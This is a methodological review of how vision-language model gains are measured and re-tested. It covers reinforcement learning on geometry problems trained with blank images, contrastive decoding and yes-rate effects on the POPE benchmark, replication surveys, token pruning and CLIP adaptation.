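They used reinforcement learning on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. For each problem, the model wrote five answers, a program checked which were correct, and the training made answers like the correct ones more likely. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 steps in four versions that differed only in what came with the question: the real diagram, a written description of it, nothing, or a plain gray image. They ran each version with three random seeds. The untrained model scored 17.5% on 601 test problems with their diagrams. The table shows the average gains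 in points.

| Training input | Gain, tested with diagrams | Share of the full gain | Gain, tested with gray canvases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | 23.8 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Description | 17.1 | 0.72 | 2.4 |
| No image | 13.7 | 0.57 | 1.5 |
| Gray canvas | 12.5 | 0.52 | 1.4 |

More than half of the gain appeared even when the training included no diagrams. The ordinary blind baseline would have missed this. The models still needed the diagrams to answer the questions, so none of the four versions gained much when gray canvases replaced the diagrams at test time. A reader who saw only that result would conclude that the improvement was visual.

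Part of the gain could come from learning to state an answer clearly, since the checking program found no answer in 104 of the untrained model's 601 responses. On the other 497 problems, training with gray canvases still produced 51% of the full gain. Ye and colleagues think the training strengthens ways of answering that do not depend on vision, and that the model can then combine these with its existing visual skills.

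With gray canvases in place of diagrams, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 19.3 points, or 0.78 of the 24.8 it gained with real diagrams. This ratio comes from one training run per version, and its interval of 0.64 to 0.92 reflects only the choice of test problems. The smaller model's seeds had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If the larger model varies as much, the 5.5-point difference falls just short of significance when run variance and item-sampling error are both added in full. The larger model may therefore have learned little or nothing extra from the diagrams. The smaller model clearly did better with real diagrams, since its worst seed with them gained 22.3 points and its best seed with gray canvases gained 13.6.

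Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern. Accuracy on the normal test rose when they trained models on Geometry3K with either blank images or diagrams from the wrong problems. In some comparisons, training with damaged inputs beat normal training. The two studies use the same models, data and training software, so they confirm each other's measurements but do not show how far the effect extends beyond geometry.

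### Why such a gain replicates

The 12.5-point gain from gray canvases would pass every statistical test described so far. It is about seven standard errors on 601 problems, and the three seeds gave 13.6, 13.1 and 10.6. It would very probably reappear on new geometry problems too, because the model has become better at answering them. Replication can show that a training procedure raises the score but not why, because in every repetition the model can get correct answers in the same way without using the image.

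Whether this matters depends on the claim. For someone who wants geometry problems solved, a gain from better reasoning is as useful as one from better vision. For a paper that claims better alignment between image and text, only the part that depends on training images counts:

visual part of the gain = gain with real training images − gain with blank training images

For the 3-billion-parameter model, this is 23.8 − 12.5, or 11.3 points. Even this gain may not reflect a general visual skill. Ye and colleagues also tested the models on pairs of coordinate plots that had the same question but different answers. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so one that ignores the images and always gives the same answer scores zero. On plots where an arrow marked the point to read, training with real geometry diagrams raised the score by 14.3 points, and training with gray canvases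 raised it by 13.8. When the model had to find a named point itself, the score rose 1.8 points with real diagrams and fell 2.8 with gray canvases. Geometry training improved the models' reading of marked values, whether or not it included the diagrams, but did little for their ability to find things in a picture.

This got worse in two longer runs of 400 steps, which used real diagrams and also trained the image encoder. The geometry score rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while the score for finding named points rose slightly and then fell from 45.5% to about 41%, below the untrained model's score. Ye and colleagues changed several settings at once in these runs, so the cause is uncertain. But a results table with only the geometry score would have made the runs look like a large success.

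The gray-canvas comparison can also confirm that a gain is visual. Ye and colleagues built training questions that cannot be answered from the text, such as asking for the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot. After 30 training steps on these questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new, more crowded plots rose from 42.5% to about 74%. When gray canvases replaced the images in training, accuracy hardly changed, and the difference between training with images and with gray canvases was about 35 points in each of four seeds. They then kept the images but added captions that often revealed the answer. The model earned almost full reward during training, but its accuracy on the new plots without captions rose by only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for the same seeds trained without captions.

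## Did contrastive decoding reduce hallucination, or only raise the scores?

Contrastive decoding methods change how a model picks its answer and need no training. The best-known version reportedly raised POPE scores by about four points. Later tests showed that it mostly made the model answer yes more often and sample less randomly, without making it better at telling which objects are in a picture. It is still partly unclear whether one later version reduces hallucination.

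### Subtracting the answer to a noisy image

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, blamed hallucination partly on habits that models pick up from their training data. When they added noise to a photograph of a black banana, the model leaned towards "yellow" and "green". Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) tries to remove such habits by subtraction. For every token, the software runs the model once with the real image and once with a copy covered in random noise. It then combines the logits, which are the raw scores a model gives to possible tokens before they become probabilities:

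new logit = (1 + α) × logit with the real image − α × logit with the noisy image

With α = 1, the value Leng and colleagues used, the formula doubles the normal logit and subtracts the noisy one. This should raise a token's score a lot if the image supports it, but only a little if the score comes from patterns in the training data, because the token should then score about as well without a clear image.

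Subtraction can also favor implausible tokens, because a token with a low logit for the real image may have an even lower one for the noisy image. VCD therefore adds a plausibility cut-off, which discards every token whose probability, given the real image, is less than a fraction β of the top token's. Leng and colleagues set β to 0.1.

Two variants keep the subtraction and the cut-off but degrade something else. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), which puts a misleading instruction, such as "You are a confused object detector", before the question and leaves the image unchanged. *Self-Introspective Decoding* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces self-introspective decoding (SID), which keeps only the 10% of image tokens that receive the least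 attention after the model's first few layers, and subtracts the resulting logits. It changes neither the image nor the instruction. Huo and colleagues argue that adding noise to a whole image is too crude, and that a model left with the least relevant parts of a picture will make mistakes that are more typical.

The table shows accuracy on POPE's random split with COCO images (COCO-random), as each team first reported it.

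| Method | Model | Decoding | Without the method | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Sampling | 83.3 | 87.7 |
| ICD | InstructBLIP-7B | Sampling | 80.7 | 86.4 |
| SID | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Sampling | 84.9 | 88.8 |
| SID | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Greedy | 88.8 | 89.3 |

The three large gains are all measured against a baseline that samples its answers. In the last row, greedy decoding alone does as well as SID with sampling, and adding SID to greedy decoding gains only half a point. The experiments in the ICD paper all used sampling, and its InstructBLIP baseline figures match those Leng and colleagues had already published.

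### More hallucination behind a higher score

Half of POPE's questions have the answer yes, so precision and recall are enough to work out how often a model affirms an absent object:

share of absent objects affirmed = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

On COCO's adversarial split, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.0% to 80.9% in the original results. Recall rose from 72.8% to 83.3%, while precision fell from 83.1% to 79.5%. By the formula, the model answered yes for 14.8% of the absent objects without VCD and 21.5% with it, so it hallucinated more even though its accuracy rose. Leng and colleagues noted that the improvement came mainly from recall and described it as a better ability to detect objects that are present.

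Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, made this pattern their main objection. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding and recorded its yes rate, the share of questions it answers with yes. On COCO-random, VCD raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% and the yes rate from 39.2% to 46.4%. On the adversarial split with GQA's images, VCD lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0% and raised the yes rate from 54.0% to 63.3%.

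These figures can be turned back into counts of answers, out of 1,500 present and 1,500 absent objects in each split:

| | COCO-random, greedy | COCO-random, VCD | GQA-adversarial, greedy | GQA-adversarial, VCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present objects affirmed | 1,145 | 1,275 | 1,274 | 1,370 |
| Absent objects affirmed | 32 | 117 | 347 | 530 |

VCD made the model answer yes more often on both splits. On COCO-random, the plain model had missed 355 present objects and reported only 32 absent ones, so most of its errors were ones that more yes answers could correct. With VCD, it correctly said yes to another 130 present objects and wrongly said yes to another 85 absent ones, a net gain of 45 correct answers, or 1.5 points. On GQA-adversarial, the plain model already said yes too often, and VCD led to 87 fewer correct answers.

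VCD's push towards "yes" comes from the noisy image. When the model was given only the noisy copy, its yes rate on COCO-random fell to 28.2%, because the noise hid much of what was there. If noise made the model hallucinate objects, that rate would have risen. Suppose that "no" leads "yes" by 0.5 logits with the real image and by 2 with the noisy one. VCD doubles the first lead to 1 and subtracts the second, so "yes" now leads by 1. This push gets stronger as the noise hides more of the image, whether or not the object is in the picture.

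Pushing the model towards yes doesn't explain every gain. In the original results for InstructBLIP on COCO-random, visual contrastive decoding (VCD) left recall almost unchanged and raised precision from 81.7% to 88.6%, so the share of absent objects that the model said were present fell from about 18% to 10%. But that comparison used sampling. When Huo and colleagues tested InstructBLIP with greedy decoding on three image collections, its average accuracy on the random splits was 84.6% without VCD and 84.5% with it.

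### How the cut-off helps a model that samples

Sampling is a poor way to answer yes-or-no questions. Yin and colleagues give the example of a photograph without a cell phone, where LLaVA-1.5 assigns a probability of 91.2% to "no" and 8.8% to "yes". Greedy decoding always gives the right answer, while sampling gets it wrong about one time in eleven. On all of COCO-random, LLaVA-1.5 scored 87.1% with greedy decoding and 83.6% with sampling.

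The cut-off removes some of these accidental errors. At β = 0.1, it discards the less likely of two answers whenever that answer's probability is below about 9%, so the model in the example can only answer "no". The cut-off doesn't depend on the noisy image, so a team can use it without any subtraction. Yin and colleagues tested this with three models on the three splits that use GQA's images. The cut-off alone raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 to 2.8 for full VCD.

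The paper concludes that the cut-off accounts for nearly all the gain under sampling and turns sampling into an approximation of greedy decoding. Both claims are somewhat too strong. Across the nine comparisons, the cut-off supplied about 70% of VCD's gain. On COCO-random, it raised LLaVA-1.5 from 83.6% to 85.4%, only half the way to the greedy score. When the model gives one answer 80% probability and the alternative 20%, the cut-off keeps both, so sampling can still pick either.

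Part of the rest may come from the doubling in VCD's formula. If the noisy image favours neither answer, doubling the logits turns odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1 and cuts the chance of sampling the less likely answer from 20% to 6%. This also brings the model closer to greedy decoding without adding any information about the picture.

Leng and colleagues reported evidence of both effects in their supplement. With greedy decoding, VCD's gain on COCO-random shrank from 4.4 points to 1.4, and precision fell from 97.3% to 91.8%. On MME's perception tasks, the score rose from 1,299 without a cut-off to 1,341 at β = 0.1 and 1,474 at β = 0.5. Yin and colleagues later got 1,475 with greedy decoding alone.

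On all three GQA splits, LLaVA-1.5 scored higher with visual contrastive decoding (VCD) and sampling than with sampling alone, but 2.8 to 5.3 points lower than with plain greedy decoding. A paper that proposes a decoding method therefore needs a greedy baseline, even if the method itself samples.

### Two methods designed to be meaningless

Yin and colleagues built two sham versions of contrastive decoding. Like sham treatments in medicine, they imitate the real method but omit the part that is supposed to work. One adds a sentence to the prompt asking the model to answer yes if possible. The other changes the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. Neither uses a degraded image or helps the model perceive the image.

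The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding, with accuracy first and the yes rate in brackets, both in percent.

| Method | COCO-random | COCO-adversarial | GQA-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy only | 87.1 (39.2) | 83.6 (42.6) | 80.9 (54.0) |
| VCD | 88.6 (46.4) | 81.9 (53.1) | 78.0 (63.3) |
| SID | 87.9 (42.3) | 82.3 (47.9) | 79.9 (57.8) |
| Sham: prompt asks for yes | 87.6 (40.2) | 83.7 (44.0) | 80.5 (55.9) |
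| Sham: close calls become yes | 89.6 (44.2) | 83.6 (50.1) | 76.4 (65.9) |

The sham method that changes close calls to "yes" scored higher than VCD on COCO-random. It correctly said yes to 1,257 present objects and wrongly to 69 absent ones, compared with 1,275 and 117 for VCD. On GQA-adversarial, both methods lost accuracy. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the prompt alone raised the COCO-random score by 3.5 points, compared with 2.5 for VCD.

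If a sham method matches VCD's score, the score alone can't show whether the two work in the same way. VCD could in principle have fixed some hallucinations and reached a similar total. Yin and colleagues write that the gains are "entirely unrelated" to mitigating hallucination. That claim requires evidence about what the subtraction does to individual answers.

### Does the subtraction single out hallucinations?

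Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, looked inside LLaVA-1.5-7B for evidence that contrastive decoding targets hallucination. They took the 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images, across all three splits, and kept those the model answered with yes. About 260 of these answers were hallucinations and 3,453 were correct. A method that targets hallucination should push the hallucinated answers away from yes more than the correct ones.

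They measured this with the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a stronger shift away from "yes" than a randomly chosen correct answer. A value of 0.5 means the shift is unrelated to hallucination, and 1 means every hallucination gets a stronger shift than every correct answer. The shifts are in log-odds, the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no".

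| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Average shift, hallucinations | Average shift, correct answers | Hallucinations pushed further towards yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 (0.49 to 0.55) | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 (0.60 to 0.67) | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 (0.66 to 0.72) | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD pushed nearly all the hallucinations further towards yes, about as strongly as it pushed the correct answers. To check that the AUC near 0.5 wasn't just the result of an insensitive test, Bendre and colleagues ran the test on an artificial shift that does suppress hallucinations, and got 0.885. The model had the necessary information, since a simple classifier could tell from its eighth layer whether the object was present, with an AUC of 0.958. But the pass with the noisy image contained much of the same information, and the subtraction cancels what both passes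 share.

The intervals for ICD and SID both exclude 0.5, so their results are less clear-cut than the paper's summary that the correction is unrelated to hallucination at every layer. ICD pushes hallucinations away from "yes", but by so little that it could rarely change an answer, since "yes" typically led "no" by 3.16. SID pushes both hallucinations and correct answers towards "yes", but pushes correct answers harder. That difference could reflect real information about the image, or it could be a side effect of the formula, which tends to add most where the model was already confident, and the model is usually more confident when it is right.

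The test is also limited to questions the model had answered with yes, whereas VCD's gains come from questions it had answered with no. In another control, which covered all 9,000 questions, Bendre and colleagues dropped the degraded pass and added the same number to the score (logit) for "yes" on every question. The best number, 0.84, is equivalent to answering yes whenever the probability of "yes" is above 30%. This gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, 85.0% for both VCD and ICD, and 85.9% for SID.

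They picked that constant on the same questions, so its score is slightly inflated. A fairer constant is each method's own average shift, which can be calculated without knowing the right answers. For VCD this constant gave 86.5%, so the variation in VCD's shift from one question to the next lowered its score by 1.4 points. For SID it gave 86.4%, a lead of half a point that the choice of images might explain. A fair comparison would also add the best constant to SID's own shift and check whether SID then beats greedy decoding with its best constant.

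Moving the threshold for yes is a real improvement for someone who needs accurate answers on tests like COCO-random. But it doesn't require the second pass through the model that VCD uses. In a timing test by Huo and colleagues, VCD took 904 seconds on one POPE split, compared with 494 for normal decoding. The right direction to move the threshold also depends on the test, as the loss on GQA-adversarial shows.

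### Captions and random noise

Captioning avoids the yes-rate problem because the model has to name objects itself. Bendre and colleagues had three models describe 500 COCO photographs and measured the share of captions that named at least one object not in the photograph (CHAIR-S, where lower is better). Both contrastive methods sampled tokens at β = 0.1.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
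|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the cut-off only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding had the lowest hallucination rate for every model. With 500 images, the standard error of a difference is about two points, so SID and greedy decoding are not clearly different on LLaVA-1.5. VCD is clearly worse than greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. On the two newer models, using the cut-off alone worked better than combining it with either method's subtraction.

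Bendre and colleagues then replaced the subtraction with random noise but kept the cut-off. They measured how much VCD changed the logits of likely tokens in LLaVA-1.5's captions, and drew random numbers with the same average and spread. With noise, 51.4% of captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 57.2% with VCD. For SID, the figures were 51.5% with noise and 51.8% with the real method. The random changes were small, so the noise results should have been close to the 53.4% for the cut-off alone, and they were. The experiment shows that VCD's subtraction brought no benefit beyond the cut-off and probably did harm.

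Their evidence from individual words is weaker. When the models named a hallucinated object, all three methods had raised its logit more often than they had lowered it. But a model is more likely to write a word whose logit has been raised, so this sample is biased towards such words. The team also examined the ten most likely candidates at each step, which largely avoids the bias. Among those candidates, SID on LLaVA-1.5 raised the logits of 59% of the real objects and lowered those of 61% of the hallucinated ones, as intended.

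On the other two models, SID raised the logits of most real and hallucinated objects, which Bendre and colleagues count as a failure to distinguish them. But probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and SID raised the logits of real objects more than those of hallucinated ones on all three models. On Qwen2.5-VL, the average increases were 0.57 and 0.23. This difference favors real objects, although the newer models' caption scores show little benefit from it.

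### The case for self-introspective decoding

Huo and colleagues had already found some of the faults in VCD. In their tests with greedy decoding, VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on COCO-random from 88.8% to 87.8%. With sampling and no cut-off, VCD scored below plain sampling. They proposed SID as a remedy and, unlike the earlier papers, tested it against greedy decoding in their main results.

Their best evidence is on captions. With greedy decoding, SID lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object by 2.3 to 12.3 points across the four models they tested, including a drop from 49.6% to 44.2% on LLaVA-1.5. Bendre and colleagues used sampling with SID in their captioning runs, so their results don't contradict this one. Yin and colleagues also used greedy decoding, but found that SID raised LLaVA-1.5's rate from 21.6% to 24.9%. Their baseline rate is less than half as high, probably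 because their captions were shorter and named fewer objects. SID may help only with long captions, but finding out would require testing both lengths with the same code.

The gain on POPE is harder to accept. Huo and colleagues report that SID raised accuracy on COCO-adversarial from 79.3% to 83.3% under greedy decoding. On a balanced test, recall can be calculated from accuracy and F1. Their figures imply that the model with SID correctly answered yes for 91% of the objects present on the random split but only 79% on the adversarial split. Both splits use the same questions about present objects, so recall should be the same under greedy decoding. Without SID it nearly is, at 87% and 88%. A copying error or a change of settings between the splits seems likely.

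The later tests found no comparable gain. On COCO-adversarial, Yin and colleagues measured 83.6% for greedy decoding, 4.3 points above the SID paper's baseline for the same model, and 82.3% for SID. Averaged over the three COCO splits, their results were 85.5% for greedy decoding, 85.6% for VCD and 85.1% for SID. Bendre and colleagues got 85.5%, 85.0% and 85.9%, in the same order. Both teams' averages changed by about half a point or less from greedy decoding, and the teams disagree on which method scored highest.

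New variants keep appearing. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Internal Fact-based Contrastive Decoding*, edit the model's internal activations to make it hallucinate, then subtract the result. They report average gains on POPE of up to 6.2 points for one model and 7.7 for another, measured against "direct decoding". *Mask What Matters* (2026) and *Beyond Logits* (2026) propose contrasts based on objects and on attention. For any such method, a large gain over sampling is weak evidence of reduced hallucination until the comparison includes greedy decoding and the yes rate.

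### Why more seeds and better statistics would not have helped

The first VCD results were statistically strong. On COCO-random, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 4.4 points. Leng and colleagues ran each test five times, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.35 points without VCD and 0.40 with it. With 3,000 questions, the gain was also about seven standard errors from zero. VCD beat the baseline in all 27 combinations of model, image collection and split, so correcting for multiple comparisons would have made little difference. Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison with sampling and also found that accuracy rose, from 83.6% to 87.8%.

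As with the training on gray canvases, these checks confirm that the score rose, but not why. Every run used the same sampled baseline and the same push towards yes. Testing on new COCO photographs would not have revealed the cause either, because the model would have missed many objects in those too, and the push towards yes would still have raised the score.

Even with greedy decoding, a paired test can support opposite conclusions on different benchmarks. If VCD only changed answers from no to yes, McNemar's test gives a z of 3.1 for the 1.5-point gain on COCO-random and −5.2 for the 2.9-point loss on GQA-adversarial. Both changes are significant, and both come from the same shift toward answering yes. A team that tested only on COCO-random could have reported a significant improvement, even though yes answers about absent objects had risen from 32 to 117.

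## How often do few-point gains hold up when tested again?

Nobody seems to have measured how often published gains for vision-language methods reappear when someone else tests them. The closest evidence comes from a handful of re-tests of particular methods, a survey of medical-imaging papers and a re-evaluation of language models on mathematics problems. Gains over an unmodified model often held up, but many gains over a simple, well-run alternative or on tests of a few dozen questions did not.

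### Three ways to test a gain again

A researcher can rerun the same code on the same questions to check whether the reported score was right and how much it depends on seeds, hardware and settings that the paper left out. Detecting luck in the choice of questions requires testing on new ones. A researcher can also test the explanation for a gain by removing or replacing the component that supposedly produces it and checking whether the score falls.

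A gain can pass one of these tests and fail another. When Yin and colleagues re-ran visual contrastive decoding, they reproduced its gain over sampling, but a sham method without any contrast could score just as high, so the contrast did not explain the gain. Anyone reporting a replication rate for the field would therefore have to specify which test they are counting.

### How many medical-imaging claims could be luck?

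*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of such claims, covering 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a selective medical-imaging conference. Of these, 126 were about classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows a disease, and 221 were about segmentation, which means outlining an organ or tumour. More than 80% of the papers claimed to beat earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers included a significance test.

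The median gap between the best and second-best method was one percentage point of accuracy for classification and 0.01 on the Dice score for segmentation. The Dice score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model's outline overlaps with an expert's. Among papers with a separate test set, the median test set size was 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

The team then estimated the probability that the second-best method was really at least as good as the best one. The papers didn't publish results for each image, so the team had to assume how often both methods were right on the same image. For classification, it used 67%, the median from its own runs of five model designs on 12 other medical tasks.

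Suppose a paper reports 80% and 79% accuracy for two methods on the same 500 images. In this example, both are right on 335 images (67%), only the first on 65 (13%), only the second on 60 (12%), and neither on 40 (8%). A Bayesian calculation can estimate the chance that the second method's true accuracy is at least as high as the first's. It starts from a flat prior, which treats every split of images among these four outcomes as equally likely before anyone sees the data. Bayes' rule combines this prior with the counts to give a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the true shares of the four outcomes. A computer draws many sets of shares from it, and the second method is at least as accurate in about 33% of them.

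The result is close to the p-value of a one-sided McNemar's test, which here is the chance of at least 66 heads in 126 tosses of a fair coin. A 5% limit on this probability therefore corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.10, which is laxer than the usual standard. Even so, the probability exceeded 5% in 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers. It exceeded 30% in 58% of classification papers and 25% of segmentation papers.

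These percentages cover only the 43 classification and 131 segmentation papers that reported enough information. The 86% for classification is 37 of 43 papers, with an interval from about 73% to 93%.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that both methods are right on 67% of images. This is impossible for methods with 90% and 89% accuracy, which must both be right on at least 79%. In such cases Christodoulou and colleagues used the nearest possible value, here 79%, which assumes that the two methods never fail on the same image. They would then disagree on 21% of images, more than two models with unrelated errors would. Wang's rule of thumb suggests about 9%. With 500 images, using 9% lowers the probability of a false claim from 31% to 24%, which is still far above 5%. For methods below 67% accuracy, the same adjustment assumes too little disagreement. The team also tried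 47% and 83% in place of 67%, and its conclusions held.

The flat prior assumes that a new method is as likely to be worse than its rival as better. The calculation overstates the risk of false claims if most new methods are real improvements, and understates that risk if few are. It also leaves out variation between training runs and any tuning on the test set, which would both raise the risk.

Nobody re-ran the methods, so these figures are not a count of failed replications. By this calculation, a claim with a 30% probability of being false is still more likely true than not. The survey shows that most of these papers did not rule out chance, and that ruling it out for a one-point gain would have taken at least 4,000 test images, eight times the median. POPE's splits come close to 4,000, but MM-Vet and V\*Bench are smaller than the typical medical test set.

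### Reasoning models on equal terms

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated published language models that solve mathematics problems. It used the same software and type of hardware for all of them, with the best sampling settings for each, and averaged ten runs on the smallest tests. Most of the models were trained with reinforcement learning, and others with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions by a stronger model.

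The table shows average gains, in points, over each model's starting score. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and each year's test here has 30 problems. The 2025 problems serve as new items.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS (three versions) | Reinforcement | +0.2 to +2.6 | −1.0 to +2.4 |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement | +6.0 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement | +7.6 | +4.7 |
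| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Reinforcement | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| s1.1-7B | Supervised | +6.7 | +13.7 |
| OpenThinker-7B | Supervised | +18.2 | +18.7 |

Open-RS's developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and two other tests, but the re-evaluation found no significant improvement. The set-up alone could produce differences nearly that large. Scores on the small tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across runs, and moving an Open-RS model to a different computing cluster changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. DeepScaleR's gain held on both years' problems, as did the gains from supervised fine-tuning.

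Hochlehnert and colleagues are sometimes too harsh. They note that the gains on AIME 2024 lie within the range of the starting model's own scores, but that range describes single runs, and the gains are averages over ten runs. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points is about 2.6 standard errors if sampling answers is the only source of uncertainty. The gain shrank to 1.7 points on the 2025 problems, which is a better reason to doubt it.

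They attribute such falls to overfitting, meaning that the methods were fitted too closely to the older problems. That is plausible for LIMR and Oat-Zero, but the model both started from solved fewer than three of the 30 problems in the 2025 test, so a modest improvement would hardly show there. On a set of 500 problems, Oat-Zero raised the same model's score from 64.3% to 79.4%, a gain too large to put down to chance. However, the developer's own instruction-tuned version of that model scored 82.9%, so the gain does not show that Oat-Zero's method was the best way to improve the model.

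Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, had similar trouble reproducing the gains claimed for models in the same family. When they averaged 64 answers per question and repeated the same evaluation, scores moved by at most 1.4 points. Switching to another published version of the AIME problems moved scores by up to 3.9 points. On a multiple-choice science test, changing the order of the options or the position of the right answer moved scores by more than 5 points in most cases. A gain can therefore be easy to reproduce with the original settings and still disappear under equally reasonable ones.

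### Pruning image tokens

Token pruning is among the most thoroughly re-tested vision-language methods. LLaVA-1.5 represents an image as 576 tokens, and pruning saves computation by discarding those that seem least useful. FastV drops the tokens that get little attention after the language model's second layer. SparseVLM chooses which tokens to keep partly by their relevance to the question.

*Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared SparseVLM and FastV with keeping tokens at random, a baseline that most earlier papers had left out. With a quarter of the tokens left, random selection preserved 95.0% of LLaVA-1.5's performance across eight benchmarks, compared with 93.5% for SparseVLM and 89.8% for FastV. On POPE, random selection scored 79.4, SparseVLM 77.6 and FastV 71.8.

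They traced part of FastV's problem to position bias, since it mostly kept tokens from the end of the sequence, which represent the bottom of the picture. When they made it keep a fixed number of tokens from each stretch of the sequence, it preserved 93.2% of performance. That closes about two thirds of the gap to random selection, so position bias explains much but not all of the failure. SparseVLM did better on a task that requires finding a named object, scoring 81.3% on single images compared with 75.2% for random selection.

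Peng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?*, tested ten pruning methods with a single toolkit and also called random pruning a surprisingly strong baseline. On InternVL3-8B, though, two methods clearly beat it. With a third of the tokens left, G-Prune averaged 70.4 over nine benchmarks and DivPrune 69.5, compared with 64.7 and 67.1 for two versions of random pruning. DivPrune keeps tokens that differ from one another, which avoids FastV's tendency to keep many from one area.

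On LLaVA-1.5, random pruning averages 52.3 across seven benchmarks and DivPrune averages 49.0. That lead comes entirely from the Chinese version of MMBench, where random pruning scored 41.6 and DivPrune 12.3. On the other six benchmarks, random pruning averages 54.1 and DivPrune 55.1. DivPrune scored 60.4 on the English version of MMBench, so its low score on the Chinese one looks more like a problem with language or answer format than a loss of visual information.

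Other studies have tested whether pruning methods succeed by finding the important tokens. Song, Ham and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?*, found that methods based on attention and methods based on diversity keep substantially different tokens but perform about equally well. *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* (2025) reports that shrinking the image beat the pruning methods on general benchmarks. With about 94% of the visual tokens removed, shrinking the image scored 66.4% on MMBench, while the best pruning method scored about 53%. On charts, where small details matter, pruning did better than shrinking. A high score on a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a pruning method keeps the right details.

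### Adapting CLIP

CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with a text description of each class. Few-shot methods adapt CLIP using a few labelled examples per class. The simplest method, a linear probe, trains only a linear classifier on CLIP's output, while adapters add more elaborate components.

*A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues, 2023) found that the leading adapters beat a good linear probe only when their hyperparameters were tuned separately for each dataset, using many more labelled images than a few-shot method should have. With one fixed setting, the adapters scored up to 21% below the probe.

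*CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) lists averages over 11 datasets for adapters without this extra tuning. Tip-Adapter-F scored 1.4 to 2.3 points below one kind of linear probe at every number of examples per class. Another adapter, TaskRes, scored 0.8 points below the same probe with one example per class but 0.8 to 1.7 points above it with more. Both adapters beat unadapted CLIP in every setting, but at least for Tip-Adapter-F, the advantage over simpler methods depended on the tuning.

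Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues also propose their own method, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in competing methods. But *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (2026) supports them for methods that blend CLIP's knowledge with the new examples. It calculates the best result that tuning the blend could achieve, and finds that a linear probe without extra labels still does better.

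Test-time adaptation adapts CLIP to unlabeled test images. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) re-ran 15 such methods with the same base models, prompts and image variations. TPT, an early method, raised average accuracy on ten datasets from 55.8% to 57.8%. Six later methods that, like TPT, adapt to one image at a time scored 0.4 to 2.0 points below it. Methods that also learn from earlier test images did better, and the best reached 59.4%.

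All but one of the methods still beat plain CLIP on those datasets, so *The Blending Ratio* overstates the result when it summarises this study as showing that most of the gains disappear. The later methods' gains over TPT did mostly disappear. The gains also depended on the base model. With SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, only TPT improved the average on the ten datasets, and by just 0.2 points.

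### Reinforcement learning, preferences and safety

For visual reinforcement learning, most re-tests examine why scores rose. Ye and colleagues trained with blank images and showed that a large gain on geometry problems need not come from better vision. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) separates the use of the image from reasoning about text. Benchmark scores rose with training, but neither ability improved consistently from the base model to the instruction-tuned model to the reinforcement-trained model. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning weakened models' visual grounding, and that supervised training followed by reinforcement learning weakened it most.

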